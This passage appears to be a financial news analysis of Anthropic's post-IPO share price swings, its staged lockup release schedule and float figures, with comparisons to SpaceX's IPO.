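The shares recovered faster than they had fallen. They rose for six straight trading days from November 25, and by December 3 they were 48% above their lowest close, based on MarketWatch's figures. Investors who had bought at the opening price were then about 9% ahead.

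Such large swings in two weeks suggest that investors disagreed too widely about what Anthropic was worth for any opening procedure to settle the question. In October, the research firm New Constructs had argued that the company might be worth as little as $144 billion, about a tenth of its value at the IPO price.

SpaceX's shares also fell below their IPO price, but took longer to do so. They closed at $118.24 on July 23, six weeks after listing, according to a market note published with The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public*. That was 12% below the IPO price, a much larger drop than Anthropic's at its lowest close.

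### When the locked-up shares become available

Anthropic, its shareholders and its underwriters set the terms of the lockup, not Nasdaq or the NYSE. The lockup ends in stages rather than all at once after 180 days. The table uses MarketWatch's figures to show the largest number of shares that holders may become free to sell at each stage. The last column adds them to the 1.127 billion shares sold in the IPO.

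| Date | Shares released, at most | Total available, at most |
|---|---|---|
| November 19, 2026 | 315 million | 1.44 billion |
| December 15, 2026 | 303 million | 1.75 billion |
| January 5, 2027 | 303 million | 2.05 billion |
| January 19, 2027 | 353 million | 2.40 billion |
| February 2, 2027 | 353 million | 2.75 billion |
| Second full trading day after the results for 2026 | 1.7 billion | 4.45 billion |

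More shares follow over the next year, in batches about two weeks apart after each set of results. The agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, including some not yet issued that depend on stock options, staff awards and convertible notes.

The first release covered current and former staff, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders. The 10% limit applied to them as a group, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). If they had all sold on November 19, their sales would have made up more than a third of the day's trading, which could explain much of the fall from $111.50. The number who sold is not public.

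In August, Anthropic was considering whether to make rank-and-file employees sell their shares through preset trading plans, according to The Standard. Employees with such a plan give instructions in advance and cannot time each sale. This could spread the selling over many days and make a sudden rush on a release date less likely.

According to the prospectus, Anthropic had about 7.73 billion Class A shares and 5.64 billion Class N shares after the offering, or 13.4 billion in total. The lower of the two totals in news reports therefore covers both classes, and the higher one, near 18 billion, probably adds options, staff awards and notes.

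Only Class A shares trade on Nasdaq, which affects the low-float adjustment. A third of the 7.73 billion Class A shares is about 2.6 billion, far fewer than the 4.5 billion needed if all 13.4 billion shares were listed. The releases up to February 2 could bring the float close to 2.6 billion. Nasdaq could then count Anthropic at or near its full listed value from the March 2027 review, and index funds would have to buy many more shares much sooner.

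Michael Kramer, an investor who set out the timetable for MarketWatch on November 20, warned that so much new supply could push the price down over the next year. Jack Selby, who runs the venture firm Copper Sky, told Bloomberg Television that the later releases might contribute to a wider market fall. The risk is real, but the schedule has been public since before the IPO, so investors who expect heavy selling can act early.

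SpaceX has already had its first lockup release, in August, which more than doubled the number of shares the public could trade. Its share price rose from about $109 at the end of July to $150.86 by the end of September.
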